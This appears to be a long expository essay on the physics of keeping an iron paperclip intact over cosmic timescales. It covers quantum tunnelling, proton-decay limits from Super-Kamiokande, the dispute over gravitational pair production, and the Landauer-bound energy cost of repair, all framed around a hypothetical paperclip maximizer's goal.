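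For a drifting clip the effect is negligible. The only steady stress on it comes from its surface tension and is about 5 kilopascals, while iron's resistance to shear is 82 gigapascals. By Sausset and colleagues' formula, reshaping the clip this way at room temperature would take a number of years with more than ten billion digits, so ordinary diffusion would reshape it first. Their mechanism also needs heat, so it stops at absolute zero.

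### Tunnelling at zero temperature

Dyson's estimate concerns a process that cold cannot stop. In quantum mechanics, a particle has a small chance of appearing on the far side of an energy barrier that it lacks the energy to climb. This is tunnelling. The time it takes follows the Gamow formula, which physicists first used for radioactive decay:

T = T₀ exp(S)

T₀ is the period of the atom's natural vibration, and S measures how hard the barrier is to cross. For an object of mass M and a barrier of average height U and thickness d, Dyson uses

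S = (8MUd²/ħ²)^(1/2)

He then needs rough values for an atom squeezing past its neighbours. For the height he takes a tenth of a Rydberg, the energy that holds a hydrogen atom together, which comes to 1.36 eV. For the thickness he takes the Bohr radius, the size of a hydrogen atom, about 0.53 ångströms. With these values nearly everything cancels, leaving only the ratio of the proton's mass to the electron's (about 1,836) and the atomic weight A:

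S = (2/5 × 1,836 × A)^(1/2) ≈ 27√A

Iron has an atomic weight of 56, so S is about 200. Multiplying e^200, or 7 × 10^86, by a vibration period of about 10^-14 seconds gives 7 × 10^72 seconds, roughly 10^65 years. Over longer times, Dyson writes, "every piece of rock behaves like a liquid".

Laboratory evidence for this sort of flow comes from a very different solid. *The Plastic Flow of Solid 4He through a Porous Membrane* (2013) describes experiments that pushed solid helium through tiny holes. Above about 1 K, the flow slowed sharply as the helium got colder, as the Arrhenius formula predicts. At lower temperatures, the flow hardly depended on temperature, which the paper interprets as a sign of quantum motion. Helium atoms are light and weakly bound to one another, so they tunnel far more easily than iron atoms.

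The figure for iron is extremely sensitive to Dyson's choices. Halving the barrier's thickness cuts the time to 10^22 years, and doubling it raises the time to 10^152. If the barrier were as thick as the distance between neighbouring iron atoms, about 4.7 Bohr radii, the same formula would give more than 10^380 years. The true time could well be much longer than 10^65 years, but none of these exponents is reliable.

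The uncertainty affects the whole question of upkeep. Black holes with the Sun's mass last about 10^67 years, and the largest about 10^100. If Dyson's number is right, clips start to flow while there is still fuel for repairing them. If the barrier is a few times thicker, they keep their shape until long after the last fuel has gone, and there is never a time when repair is both necessary and possible. (Dyson also assumes that protons never decay. If they do, the clip may run out of atoms first.)

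Once the atoms can move, the wire becomes a ball because a ball has the least surface for its volume. Atoms at a surface have fewer neighbours to bond with, which gives the surface extra energy, about 2,410 ergs per square centimetre for cold solid iron according to Hensley and Draine. The clip's 5 square centimetres of surface therefore hold about 1.2 millijoules. A one-gram iron ball, 6 millimetres across, has 1.2 square centimetres of surface, which hold only 0.3 millijoules. Near absolute zero, an atom can tunnel to a position of lower energy but not to one of higher energy, so the moves add up in one direction. A wire this thin might first pinch into a row of beads, as a thin stream of water does, but the paperclip's shape would be lost either way.

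Surface tension rounds a clip, because it is tens of billions of times stronger than the clip's own gravity. Gravity is stronger only in lumps more than about 15 metres across, so Dyson's claim that gravity rounds objects is right only for things as large as planets or large boulders.

Full rounding also takes longer than a single atomic step. To cross a millimetre of iron, an atom must make about 4 million steps in a straight line, or about 10^13 if it moves at random. This adds between 7 and 13 to the exponent of the estimated time, which is small compared with the uncertainty about the barrier.

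The nuclei are much more stable. Dyson calculates that over about 10^1500 years, light elements fuse and heavy ones break up until all ordinary matter is iron. A clip of iron-56 is already in this final state. The same process limits how much a maximizer could gain from using a heavier metal, if its goal allowed one. A tungsten atom weighs over three times as much as an iron atom, which raises Dyson's tunnelling time to about 10^137 years, but tungsten nuclei, unlike iron nuclei, can release energy by breaking up.

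### Gravity and storage

One advantage of storing clips together is that the outer ones shield the rest from cosmic rays. Hippke et al. estimate that stopping nearly all of these rays takes several metres of shielding. In a pile with a radius of 10 kilometres, the outermost 10 metres hold only 0.3% of the clips.

A pile that grows too large crushes its contents. In a solid ball of density ρ and radius R, the pressure at the centre is

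P = (2π/3)Gρ²R²

The pressure at the centre of a ball of iron under its own gravity reaches 250 megapascals at a radius of about 170 kilometres, which is about the stress at which mild steel starts to deform permanently. Paperclips have gaps between them, so the load falls on the few points where they touch and can bend them. In a perfectly solid ball, the pressure would be equal from all sides and would not bend anything.

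The real limit for loose clips is therefore lower. If they fill a fifth of the space, the central pressure in a pile of 10 kilometres' radius is about 34 kilopascals. This loads each clip with something like 17 newtons, the weight of a full wine bottle and a bit more, and would begin to bend it. At a radius of 1 kilometre the load is a hundred times smaller. Clean iron surfaces also tend to weld together when they touch in a vacuum, so the maximizer would need a thin coating or spacer between clips. (All of this is approximate arithmetic.)

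Iron with the mass of the Sun would make about 300 trillion piles of the larger size, and something has to keep them from falling together. Orbits would keep them apart only temporarily, because orbiting bodies lose energy by emitting gravitational waves. Dyson estimates that this loss would bring the Earth into the Sun in 10^20 years and stars to the centre of a galaxy in 10^24 years.

Collisions would come much earlier. Suppose the maximizer converts 100 billion suns and leaves the product moving in random directions at 200 kilometres per second, within Dyson's typical galactic radius of 3 × 10^17 kilometres. A 10-kilometre pile would hit another about once in 500 trillion years, and a loose clip would hit another about once in 50 million years, because small objects have more area for their mass. No clip would survive a collision at that speed. Orbits that all run in the same direction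 would make collisions rarer, but the chance encounters that break up galaxies would gradually scramble them.

Cosmic expansion is a better way to keep piles apart. If dark energy is constant, it pushes apart any swarm whose average density is below about 10^-26 kilograms per cubic metre, and no two piles in the swarm ever meet again. At that density, there would be one 10-kilometre pile in each cube with sides 540 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Single clips would be about 43,000 kilometres apart and would not crush one another or weld together.

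Escaping from the Milky Way requires a speed of about 550 kilometres per second, and reaching that speed takes only about a five-thousandth of the energy released by fusing the same mass of hydrogen into iron. The maximizer would have to accelerate the piles before the fusion energy was gone. After that, the piles would need no steering, and nothing in the table would require a decision.

| Hazard | Timescale for an exposed clip | Passive defence |
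|---|---|---|
| Dust near a star | About 2 × 10^7 years to wear through | Distance from stars; a place inside a pile |
| Dust between stars | About 2 × 10^13 years to wear through | Collecting the dust; a place inside a pile |
| Stellar wind at the Earth's distance | 2.5 × 10^7 to 2.5 × 10^9 years | Distance, or no stars |
| Cosmic rays | About 10^12 years to move each atom once | Several metres of cover; no exploding stars |
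| Collisions on random orbits | About 5 × 10^7 years for loose clips | Dispersal beyond the reach of mutual gravity |
| Evaporation | 10^31 years per atom at 300 K; 10^7,550 at 2.7 K | Cold |
| Thermal diffusion | 6 × 10^19 years per step at 300 K; 10^4,800 at 2.7 K | Cold |
| Tunnelling | 10^65 years on Dyson's estimate, possibly above 10^380 | None for iron; heavier atoms if the goal allows |
| Crushing and welding | As soon as the pile is too large or the clips touch | Piles under about 10 km in radius; spacers |

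## Proton decay and other losses of matter that repair cannot reverse

Keeping a paperclip cold and placing it carefully protects it only if its protons and neutrons last. Many theories predict that they decay, and in most of those theories the paperclip would lose its matter long before its atoms could tunnel out of place, which Dyson estimated would take 10^65 years.

### Why protons might decay

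A proton consists of three quarks. Electrons, neutrinos and positrons (the electron's antiparticle) belong to a separate group, the leptons, and no one has observed a quark turning into a lepton. Grand unified theories treat electromagnetism and the two nuclear forces as a single force that looks like three at low energies. These theories would explain why the charges of the proton and the electron cancel exactly, but they also put quarks and leptons in the same family and require new, very heavy particles that turn one into the other. Two of the proton's quarks can exchange such a particle and become a positron and an antiquark. The antiquark then joins the third quark to make a neutral pion, which quickly decays into two gamma rays.

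The decay is slow because the heavy particle has far more mass than the proton can supply. Liu, Terada and colleagues (2026), in *Search for proton decay into a single charged antilepton*, put the energy of unification at around 10^15 to 10^16 GeV, while a proton's mass is 0.938 GeV. The lifetime is very roughly

τ ≈ M⁴/(α²m⁵)

where M is the heavy particle's mass, m is the proton's mass and α is the strength of the unified force, about 1/40. (This is a textbook estimate, in units where the speed of light and ħ equal 1.) With M at 10^15 GeV, the lifetime is about 5 × 10^31 years. With M ten times larger, it is ten thousand times longer.

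### The search at Super-Kamiokande

An experiment can look for proton decay on a timescale of 10^34 years by watching 10^34 protons for one year. Super-Kamiokande is a tank of 50,000 tonnes of very pure water under 1,000 metres of rock in Japan. The standard analysis uses the middle 22,500 tonnes, which contain about 7.5 × 10^33 protons. Fast charged particles in the water give off cones of light, and more than 11,000 sensors on the walls record them as rings. A decay into a positron and a neutral pion would produce up to three rings, whose energies add up to the mass of a proton.

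Neutrinos from the atmosphere sometimes produce a similar pattern, so the experimenters compare the number of events they find with the number expected from neutrinos alone. Abe, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *Search for proton decay via p→e+π0π0 and p→μ+π0π0*, found one candidate for each decay mode in 401,000 tonne-years of data, consistent with the neutrino background. If protons lived for 10^34 years on average, about 13 would have decayed during the search, though the detector would have missed some.

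The strongest limit is still for decay into a positron and a neutral pion, which Takenaka and colleagues set at 2.4 × 10^34 years in 2020, using a larger volume of the same tank. Super-Kamiokande has since published limits for other modes, including in *Search for proton decay via p→e+η and p→μ+η* (2024). The table gives the shortest lifetimes that the data allow at 90% confidence. An antimuon is a heavier relative of the positron, and an eta is a heavier relative of the pion.

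| Other decay products | With a positron | With an antimuon | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral pion | 2.4 × 10^34 years | 1.6 × 10^34 years | Takenaka and colleagues |
| Eta | 1.4 × 10^34 years | 7.3 × 10^33 years | *Search for proton decay via p→e+η and p→μ+η* |
| Two neutral pions | 7.2 × 10^33 years | 4.5 × 10^33 years | Abe and colleagues |
| One invisible massless particle | 1.72 × 10^33 years | 6.1 × 10^32 years | Liu and colleagues |

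Limits are weaker when a neutrino carries away part of the energy undetected. Jung, Abe and colleagues (2025), in *Search for nucleon decay via p→νπ+ and n→νπ0*, set lower limits on the lifetime of 3.5 × 10^32 years for proton decay into a neutrino and a charged pion, and 1.4 × 10^33 years for neutron decay into a neutrino and a neutral pion. The proton limit is slightly below the 3.9 × 10^32 years that the experiment reported in 2014, although the team had nearly three times as much data. They had revised their physics models and included more sources of error.

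Each limit applies to one decay mode, so a proton that mostly decayed in a way that is hard to detect could have a total lifetime below 10^34 years. There is no upper limit on the lifetime, and protons may never decay. The data have ruled out the simplest unified theories, but Liu and colleagues point out that more elaborate ones predict lifetimes beyond the current limits.

### What happens to one paperclip

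A one-gram clip contains about 6 × 10^23 nucleons, the common name for protons and neutrons. If each has an average lifetime of 10^34 years, the clip loses one about every 17 billion years, which is longer than the present age of the universe. At 2.4 × 10^34 years, the gap is 40 billion years. (The rest of this example is arithmetic from standard nuclear data. It uses 10^34 years and assumes that neutrons in iron decay as fast as protons.)

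One decay does very little damage to the clip. It releases 938 million electronvolts, but most of that energy escapes, because positrons and gamma rays at these energies pass easily through a millimetre of iron. A nucleus of iron-56 that loses a proton becomes manganese-55, which is stable. If it loses a neutron instead, it becomes iron-55, which turns into manganese-55 within a few years. The pion from the decay sometimes knocks other nucleons loose on its way out. The recoiling nucleus displaces at most a few thousand of the clip's 10^22 atoms, so the damage is similar to that from a cosmic ray.

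The losses change the wire's composition before they noticeably thin it. Any of an iron nucleus's 56 nucleons can decay, so after about 2 × 10^32 years the average nucleus has lost one, and nearly two-thirds of the atoms are no longer iron-56. Half the mass is gone after 7 × 10^33 years, when the average nucleus is about as heavy as silicon. After 2.3 × 10^34 years a tenth of the mass is left, mostly as very light elements, and the last nucleon decays at around 5 × 10^35 years. The clip therefore stops meeting a goal that requires steel long before it stops meeting one that requires only mass.

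### Why spare atoms do not help

A maximizer could try to replace the lost atoms from a reserve, but the reserve decays at the same rate as the clips, and cooling or shielding it does not slow the decay.

Suppose the maximizer has enough iron for N clips and turns all of it into clips at once. If a clip with half its metal counts as half a clip, the time-weighted count is

U = N ∫ e^(−t/τ) dt = Nτ

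Now suppose it holds back a fraction f and uses it to top up the clips. They stay whole for a time τ ln(1/(1−f)), after which the reserve is empty and they start to shrink. The count becomes

U = (1 − f)[1 + ln(1/(1 − f))] Nτ

which is less than Nτ for any reserve at all. Holding back half the iron keeps the clips whole for 7 × 10^33 years, but it lowers the total by 15%. An agent that counts clip-seconds does better with no reserve. (No source seems to make this calculation, but it follows from the definition of the goal.)

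Repair is more useful if only whole clips of iron count. The maximizer could collect worn clips and recast them into fewer good ones. Turning 56 nuclei of manganese-55 into 55 of iron-56 would release a little energy, since iron is more tightly bound. A fixed procedure could do this and keep every remaining clip in perfect condition, but the number of clips would still halve every 7 × 10^33 years.

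### Storing the mass in another form

Perhaps the maximizer could store its mass in a form that doesn't decay and turn it back into iron later. This is speculation, and no published work seems to analyse it.

Mass stored in a large black hole would far outlast the protons in a paperclip, but it would be hard to turn back into iron. Only a black hole lighter than about 10^10 kilograms is hot enough to emit many protons, and it emits antiprotons in equal numbers. By Hawking's formula, a black hole that light lasts less than three million years.

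Even perfect storage would gain the standard maximizer nothing. A nucleon's chance of decaying does not depend on its age, so it lasts another 10^34 years on average no matter when it goes into a clip. Making a clip later gives the same clip-seconds at a later date. Storage makes sense only for an agent that wants some paperclips to exist in the very distant future.

To increase the total, the maximizer would have to catch the decay products and make new nucleons from their energy. Two proton decays release just enough energy to create one proton and one antiproton. No known conservation law forbids this, but the goal would have to accept paperclips made of anti-iron, which must be stored well away from the ordinary ones. A machine that recovered half the energy each time would double the total count. But present accelerators turn less than a millionth of the energy they use into antiprotons,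 and the machine's own nucleons would also decay.

### Virtual black holes and Dyson's four cases

Gravity might destroy protons even if grand unified theories are wrong. Quantum fluctuations may briefly create tiny black holes inside a proton. If quarks fell into one, it could evaporate into a positron and other light particles, because a black hole does not preserve the number of quarks that fell in. *An upper limit to the lifetime of stellar remnants* (Falcke, Wondrak and van Suijlekom, 2024) states that earlier papers on this idea could not provide a proper timescale. The lifetime formula above gives a rough estimate of 10^45 years if α is 1 and M is the Planck mass, 1.2 × 10^19 GeV, where gravity becomes strong for single particles. The clip would then lose a nucleon about every 10^21 years. Without a working theory of quantum gravity, this estimate is little more than a guess.

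Dyson assumed for simplicity that protons are stable and asked whether a whole lump of matter could collapse into a black hole by tunnelling. The barrier is the matter's resistance to being squeezed. The lump does not have to cross it all at once, because a small piece can collapse first and the new hole then swallows the rest. His estimate of the time is

T = T₀ exp(120 N^(4/3))

where N is the number of electrons in a piece of iron as heavy as the smallest possible black hole. Nobody knows that mass, so he considered four possibilities.

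| Smallest possible black hole | Time for larger objects to collapse | What lasts for ever |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum | Comparatively short; the formula fails | Only radiation |
| Planck mass, 2 × 10^-5 grams | 10^(10^26) years | Dust grains under about 0.1 millimetres |
| 3 × 10^14 grams | About 10^(10^52) years | Objects up to about 300 million tonnes |
| 4 × 10^33 grams, about two Suns | 10^(10^76) years | Planets |

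(The third row follows from his formula and his value for the mass, which he describes in words as only "a few million tons".)

Dyson thought the second case most likely. Hawking's theory conflicts with the two larger minimum masses because it predicts that a black hole shrinks to about the Planck mass before it disappears. Dyson also doubted the first case because he saw no reason why a proton that could decay at all would not decay quickly.

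In the second case, a one-gram clip is about 50,000 times too heavy to last for ever. A maximizer could get below the limit by making its clips 37 times smaller in every direction, from wire about 4 millimetres long. Small clips would be a good choice anyway for an agent that simply counts them. But long before any collapse, tunnelling would have turned clips of either size into balls or beads, with no fuel left to restore them. The collapse could therefore matter to an agent that values lumps of iron, but hardly to one that values paperclips. (The application to paperclips is an inference.)

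### Does gravity evaporate everything?

Falcke, Wondrak and van Suijlekom argue that all dense objects slowly evaporate through gravity alone. They build on their earlier letter, *Gravitational Pair Production and Black Hole Evaporation* (2023). Quantum theory predicts that pairs of particles and antiparticles constantly appear and vanish in empty space. A strong electric field can make both particles real by pulling them apart before they vanish, a process called the Schwinger effect. The three physicists argue that curved spacetime can do the same, so an object doesn't need a black hole's horizon to radiate its mass away.

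In their model, the lifetime depends almost entirely on density:

τ ≈ 3.4 × 10^68 years × (ρ_NS/ρ)^(3/2)

where ρ is the object's density and ρ_NS is a typical neutron star's, 3.3 × 10^14 grams per cubic centimetre. They get about 10^68 years for neutron stars, 10^78 for white dwarfs and 3 × 10^89 for the Moon. The same formula gives about 10^89 years for solid iron, and the clip would lose one nucleon's worth of mass every 10^65 years.

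Falcke and colleagues caution that a single nucleon may not be able to decay this way, because each emitted pair carries far less energy than a nucleon's mass. They suggest that small losses might accumulate until a proton decays. They also note that their approximation leaves out higher-order terms, and they see little hope of testing the effect on large objects.

Other physicists object to the calculation. Ferreiro, Navarro-Salas and Pla (2023), in *Comment on "Gravitational Pair Production and Black Hole Evaporation"*, applied the letter's formula to cases with known answers. A purely magnetic field creates no particles, but the formula gives a negative rate, which would mean a greater than 100% chance that empty space stays empty. The formula also predicts particle creation in a model of expanding space where an exact calculation gives none.

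*Reply to "Comment on 'Gravitational Pair Production and Black Hole Evaporation'"* (2023), from the letter's three authors, calls the argument from a concrete example incorrect and cites other work in which particles appear without a horizon. According to Ferreiro and colleagues, the reply also restricts the formula to stationary situations and suggests that higher-order terms might remove some of the conflicts. They respond that de Sitter space, the geometry of a universe with only constant dark energy, counts as stationary, and the formula gives a negative rate there too. *Inconsistency with De Sitter Spacetime* (2023) objects to the method on the same ground.

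Two later papers try to locate the error. In *Complex effective actions and gravitational pair creation*, Akhmedov, Diakonov and Schubert (2024) trace it to a mathematical shortcut that treats time as a fourth direction of space. The shortcut drops the condition that only sufficiently rapid changes in the gravitational field can create particles. With the condition restored, an unchanging field creates none, at least at this level of approximation. In *Nonlocal effective action and particle creation in D dimensions*, Boasso, Franchino Viñas and Mazzitelli (2024) reach the same conclusion for weak fields. They note that the original reasoning would predict particle creation even where nothing varies in space or time, which is clearly wrong. Calculations around ordinary stars also show no outward flow of energy. Their argument doesn't rule out Hawking radiation, because a horizon may change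 the result.

In *Particle Creation in a Cosmological Background in Analogy to the Schwinger Effect* (2025, revised May 2026), the original group writes that its earlier method corresponds to a field in a thermal state, one already full of warm radiation. In the group's new calculation, a gravitational field that switches on and off in an expanding space creates particles. At high frequencies in flat space, their temperature is higher when the switching is faster. But the critics already accepted that changing fields create particles, so this result does not show that an unchanging object evaporates.

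Boasso and colleagues' argument covers very weak, almost unchanging gravitational fields like that of a paperclip drifting alone, so the evaporation claim probably fails for paperclips. If the claim is right, the clips would last about 10^89 years, and spare iron would evaporate along with them, as with proton decay.

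## The minimum energy cost of detecting and correcting damage

As long as a clip still has its atoms, a machine can in principle put displaced ones back. The minimum energy this repair requires follows from Landauer's bound, which the physicist Rolf Landauer published in 1961 while studying how much power a computer must use.

### Erasing one bit

Picture a memory made of one particle and two wells with a barrier between them. The particle in the left well means 0, and in the right well it means 1. Someone wants to reset the memory to 0 without knowing what it holds. Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015), in *Information and thermodynamics*, derive the cost roughly as follows:

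1. Before the reset, the particle is equally likely to be in either well. With two possibilities, the memory's entropy is k ln 2.
2. After the reset there is one possibility, and the entropy is k ln 1, which is zero.
3. By the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy cannot fall on average, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2.
4. Surroundings at temperature T that absorb heat Q gain entropy Q/T. Therefore Q ≥ kT ln 2.

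Both wells have the same energy, so the memory cannot supply this heat, and whoever resets it has to do the work. At room temperature the bound is about 3 × 10^-21 joules per bit, whatever the memory is made of. An unreliable reset requires less work. If it succeeds with probability p, the bound becomes kT[ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)], which is 0.19 kT at 80% success and zero at 50%, where the bit stays as random as it was before.

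Heat is only the usual way to get rid of the entropy. The physicist Charles Bennett points out in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon* (2011) that a machine could scramble the arrangement of something nearby instead. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, put the exchange rate at one bit of negentropy for each bit of error, at any temperature. (They and Sandberg's group disagree about whether a civilization gains by waiting for a colder universe.)

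Not everyone agrees about which step must dissipate energy. *Maxwell's Demon Is Foiled by the Entropy Cost of Measurement, Not Erasure* (2025) attributes the dissipation to measurement, as some physicists did before Bennett. The philosophers John Earman and John Norton object that a principle derived from the second law cannot independently defend that law. Bennett considers this the best of the objections he answers. Neither objection matters much for upkeep, because a repair machine repeatedly measures, acts and resets, and the second law applies to the whole cycle.

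### Laboratory tests

Bérut and his co-workers made the first direct test of the bound in 2012. They held a glass bead two thousandths of a millimetre across in water, using a laser that switched between two positions 10,000 times a second to create two wells. The well the bead sat in stored one bit. To erase the bit, they lowered the barrier between the wells, dragged the water past the bead to push it into the left well, and raised the barrier again. They calculated the heat released from the bead's path. The heat fell as they lengthened the erasure from 5 to 40 seconds, and extrapolating to infinitely slow erasure gave 0.72 kT, compared with the theoretical minimum of 0.693 kT.

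In that first test, the team tuned the force by hand and averaged only over runs in which the bead ended up on the correct side. They did not measure the heat from moving the barrier, which they estimated from simulations at about a tenth of the bound. Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, used a higher barrier and achieved complete erasure with 0.71 ± 0.03 kT. They also ran a control with nearly the same manipulations but no tilt, so the particle ended up on either side at random and no information was lost. This took 0.05 ± 0.03 kT, close to the expected zero. The control matters more than the extra precision because it links the energy use to the loss of information rather than to the handling of the particle. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) describes an experiment that found the same thing with electric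 charge. Moving the charge without erasing known information can dissipate much less than kT ln 2.

More recent work uses a tiny vibrating bar, or cantilever, whose position stores the bit. In slow erasures it reaches the bound to within 1%, according to Barros, Whitelam and colleagues (2026), in *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure*. Their own interest is in speed. For an erasure that lasts a time τ, well above the bar's settling time, they find an average cost of

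W = kT(ln 2 + B/τ)

where B is about four of the bar's vibrations, or 4 milliseconds. An erasure of 100 vibrations therefore costs 6% more than the bound, and one of 10 vibrations costs 60% more. At higher speeds the bar has no time to shed its heat, and simple methods start to leave the bit in the wrong state. Control sequences that a neural network had learned in simulation kept failures to between 0.1% and 1%.

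In *Fooling the Landauer bound with a demon biased thermal bath*, Dago and Bellon (2026) erased a bit using only 78% of the energy set by the Landauer bound. Their electronics switched the bar from one well to the other slightly late, which drew energy out at each crossing and in effect cooled the bar. But switching late required the electronics to store which well the bar had come from. Dago and Bellon conclude that the bound still holds once this stored information is counted. A repair machine that seemed to beat the bound would probably also be keeping a record that it had not yet used energy to erase.

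### Reversible computation and the record of errors

Most computing steps lose information. An AND gate that outputs 0 could have had any of three input pairs, and the output doesn't show which. *Reversible computation* uses only steps that a machine can undo. For example, adding x to a blank register y copies x into it, and subtracting x makes y blank again.

Bennett's method turns any ordinary calculation into a reversible one. The machine saves its intermediate results, copies out the answer, and reverses every step until the working memory is blank. In principle, the energy lost per step approaches zero as the machine slows down. Bennett cites the copying of DNA into RNA as a natural process that comes close to this.

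A reversible machine can inspect an undamaged paperclip without dissipating energy, because its readings match the design and it can clear them by subtracting the design. Repairing a defect leaves a record that the machine can't clear this way. Suppose that atom number 5 is out of place in one clip and atom number 9 in another, and the machine repairs both. The clips are now identical, so the only record of which atom was out of place in each is in the machine's memory. The machine has nothing to subtract from that record, so it must either keep it or erase it and dissipate at least the energy required by Landauer's principle. Sandberg and colleagues make the same point about computer memory, noting that a machine can postpone the dissipation by moving an error onto a spare bit, but has to reset that bit before using it again.

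Correcting errors inside the machine takes additional energy. *Limitations of Noisy Reversible Computation* proves that if every bit flips with probability p at each step, a reversible circuit keeps at most a fraction (1 − 2p)² of its remaining information per step. If p is 1%, less than 2% remains after 100 steps. *Reversible cellular automata in presence of noise rapidly forget everything* (2021) reaches a similar result for reversible machines made of a grid of cells that update by a fixed rule.

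Correcting errors requires a steady supply of blank bits to carry them away. *Reversible Fault-Tolerant Logic* estimates that a machine needs to replace only as many bits as there are bits of entropy, because it can first compress the entropy into a small part of its memory. But if correction uses one and a half bits per operation, the machine has no advantage over an irreversible one, since an ordinary logic gate needs no more than that. Levitin and Toffoli, in *Thermodynamic cost of reversible computing*, likewise conclude that correcting errors inevitably dissipates energy.

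### Locating one displaced atom

Asking which half of a one-gram clip holds the displaced atom, then which half of that half, and so on, takes 73 questions, because 2^73 is about 10^22, the number of atoms in the clip. The location is therefore a record of 73 bits. (If the machine also has to note where the atom went, and it is within a thousand sites of its gap, that adds another ten.)

At today's background temperature of 2.7 K, kT ln 2 is 2.6 × 10^-23 joules. Erasing 73 bits takes at least 1.9 × 10^-21 joules, or about 0.012 electronvolts (eV). At the de Sitter temperature of about 2.7 × 10^-30 K, erasing the same record takes at least 1.9 × 10^-51 joules, or 1.2 × 10^-32 eV. No source seems to have worked this example, but it applies the bound directly. The table compares the result with other energies on the same scale.

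| Step | Energy (eV) |
|---|---|
| Erasing 73 bits at the de Sitter temperature | 1.2 × 10^-32 |
| Erasing 73 bits at 2.7 K | 0.012 |
| Erasing 73 bits at room temperature | 1.3 |
| Moving an atom one place through solid iron | 2.6 |
| Pulling an atom off an iron surface | 4.1 |
| Knocking an atom out of its place in the crystal | about 40 |
| One X-ray photon with a wavelength as short as the atomic spacing | about 5,000 |

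At 2.7 K, moving an atom one place takes about 200 times as much energy as erasing the record of where it was. At the de Sitter temperature the ratio is around 10^32, because cooling reduces the energy needed for erasure almost to zero but doesn't lower the energy barrier between neighboring atomic sites.

The 2.6 eV is not necessarily lost, though. An atom that a cosmic ray has wedged between its neighbours, together with the gap it left behind, stores several electronvolts. Putting it back releases that energy, and an ideal machine would recover what it lent the atom to get over the barrier and make a small profit, even after paying for its 73 bits. So for radiation damage, thermodynamics sets no net cost at 2.7 K at all. (This is an inference from standard figures for defects in metals.)

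A badly designed machine could easily use far more energy keeping records than repairing atoms. Suppose it checks all 10^22 sites, writes one bit for each, and then erases the whole register. As Bennett explains, a general-purpose eraser uses kT ln 2 of energy per bit, including bits whose values the machine could have computed. Erasing the register at 2.7 K would take 0.26 joules even for an undamaged clip, 10^20 times the energy needed to record one defect.

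It is cheaper to let damage accumulate and fix it in batches. If one atom in a million is out of place, a list of all the gaps needs only about 21 bits per gap, because each is one in a million and not one in 10^22. (These figures are again arithmetic.)

### Holding a shape that matter tends to lose

Radiation pushes atoms into positions of higher energy, but tunnelling, which slowly rounds a clip, moves them to positions of lower energy. Reversing the rounding therefore requires energy. In *Minimum energetic cost to maintain a target nonequilibrium state*, Horowitz, Zhou and England (2017) calculate the minimum power needed for this kind of work.

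Their simplest example has two states. A pair of proteins can be separate, which the cell needs, or stuck together, which has a lower energy by an amount ΔE. Left alone, the pair tends to stick after a typical time τ. The cell burns fuel to pull them apart, and wants to find them stuck only a small fraction ε of the time. When ε is small, the power is at least

P ≈ [ΔE + kT ln(1/ε)]/τ

The first term is the energy needed to replace what the proteins lose each time they stick. The second is the energy needed for reliability, and it grows slowly, since making ε a thousand times smaller adds only about 7 kT per failure. To reach this minimum, the repair process must work much faster than the damage, so that it can run almost reversibly. *Information-theoretic bound on the entropy production to maintain a classical nonequilibrium distribution* (Horowitz and England, 2017) extends the result to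 several other kinds of control.

The formula treats the energies of the states as given. Horowitz and his co-authors note that anyone able to change those energies could make the desired state the stable one. The change would take energy once, and upkeep would then take none. If a maximizer's goal accepted iron balls, its desired state would already be stable, because iron settles into a ball.

For a wire clip, the formula gives an absurdly small number. A one-gram wire has about 0.9 millijoules more surface energy than a ball of the same mass. If atoms start to change places after 10^65 years, as Dyson estimated, replacing the lost energy takes less than 3 × 10^-76 watts. The 10^-28 watts from a black hole with the Sun's mass would in principle be enough for all the clips from more than a thousand galaxies of 100 billion suns each. By then the surroundings would have long been at the de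 Sitter temperature, so the kT term hardly counts. (No real machine would come anywhere near this figure, which is arithmetic from Dyson's rate and ignores the problem of getting the energy from the hole to the clips.)

### Remembering a bit

A repair machine also needs to preserve its instructions and the design of a clip. In *Cost of remembering a bit of information*, Chiuchiù, López-Suárez and colleagues (2017) studied how much energy it takes to keep one bit for a given time with a given risk of loss. Their model stores the bit as a particle in one of two wells. The particle's likely positions gradually spread out within its well, and it may eventually cross into the other. A periodic refresh squeezes the spread back towards the middle of the well. Each refresh takes at least kT ln(σ_f/σ_i) of energy, where σ_f and σ_i are the widths of the spread before and after the refresh.

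As refreshes become more frequent, each has less spreading to undo, and the total energy they use falls towards zero. The team tested a single refresh with a magnet on the tip of a cantilever, and the energy used approached the theoretical minimum when they worked slowly. But refreshes can't be both slow and very frequent, and at realistic durations friction raises the energy used by orders of magnitude. The total also goes to zero if each refresh barely squeezes the particle, which amounts to choosing a good enough barrier and leaving the bit alone.

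Chiuchiù and colleagues also find a limit on how long any such memory can last. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle prevents the refresh from squeezing the particle to a point, so each refresh leaves a small chance of losing the bit. For one micromechanical memory that refreshes every 6.6 milliseconds, they calculate a maximum of about 2 years at a one-in-a-million risk of loss, or 200 years at one in ten thousand. Their refresh never checks whether the bit has already flipped. A plan that has to last 10^65 years can get around the limit by keeping several copies and correcting the odd one out, but it must erase a record whenever a copy is wrong.

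Cooling reduces bit flips only until tunnelling becomes their main cause. Sandberg and colleagues give the chance of a thermal flip as proportional to exp(−E/kT) and the chance of a flip by tunnelling as about exp(−2r√(2mE)/ħ), where E is the height of the barrier, r the size of the bit and m the mass of the part that moves. Only the chance of a thermal flip depends on temperature. In their example of a supercluster's matter divided into as many bits as possible, tunnelling becomes the limit below about 10^-8 K. Bits made of whole atoms would be so much heavier that they would hardly ever flip by tunnelling.

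Some memory designs need power just to hold a bit. *Optimal control of bit erasure in stochastic random access memory* (Chen and Limmer, 2026) compared models of the two common kinds of computer memory. Dynamic memory wasted the least energy when it worked very slowly. Static memory wasted the least at a finite speed, because it constantly uses energy to maintain its state. Static memory would therefore use too much energy in a machine that waits trillions of years between repairs.

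### What a working machine would use

All these minimums leave out most of the energy a real machine uses. Jun and colleagues, for instance, count the work done on their particle but not the energy used by the computer, camera and lamp that the experiment needed. They put the least energy used by a switching operation in computers of the time at about 1,000 kT.

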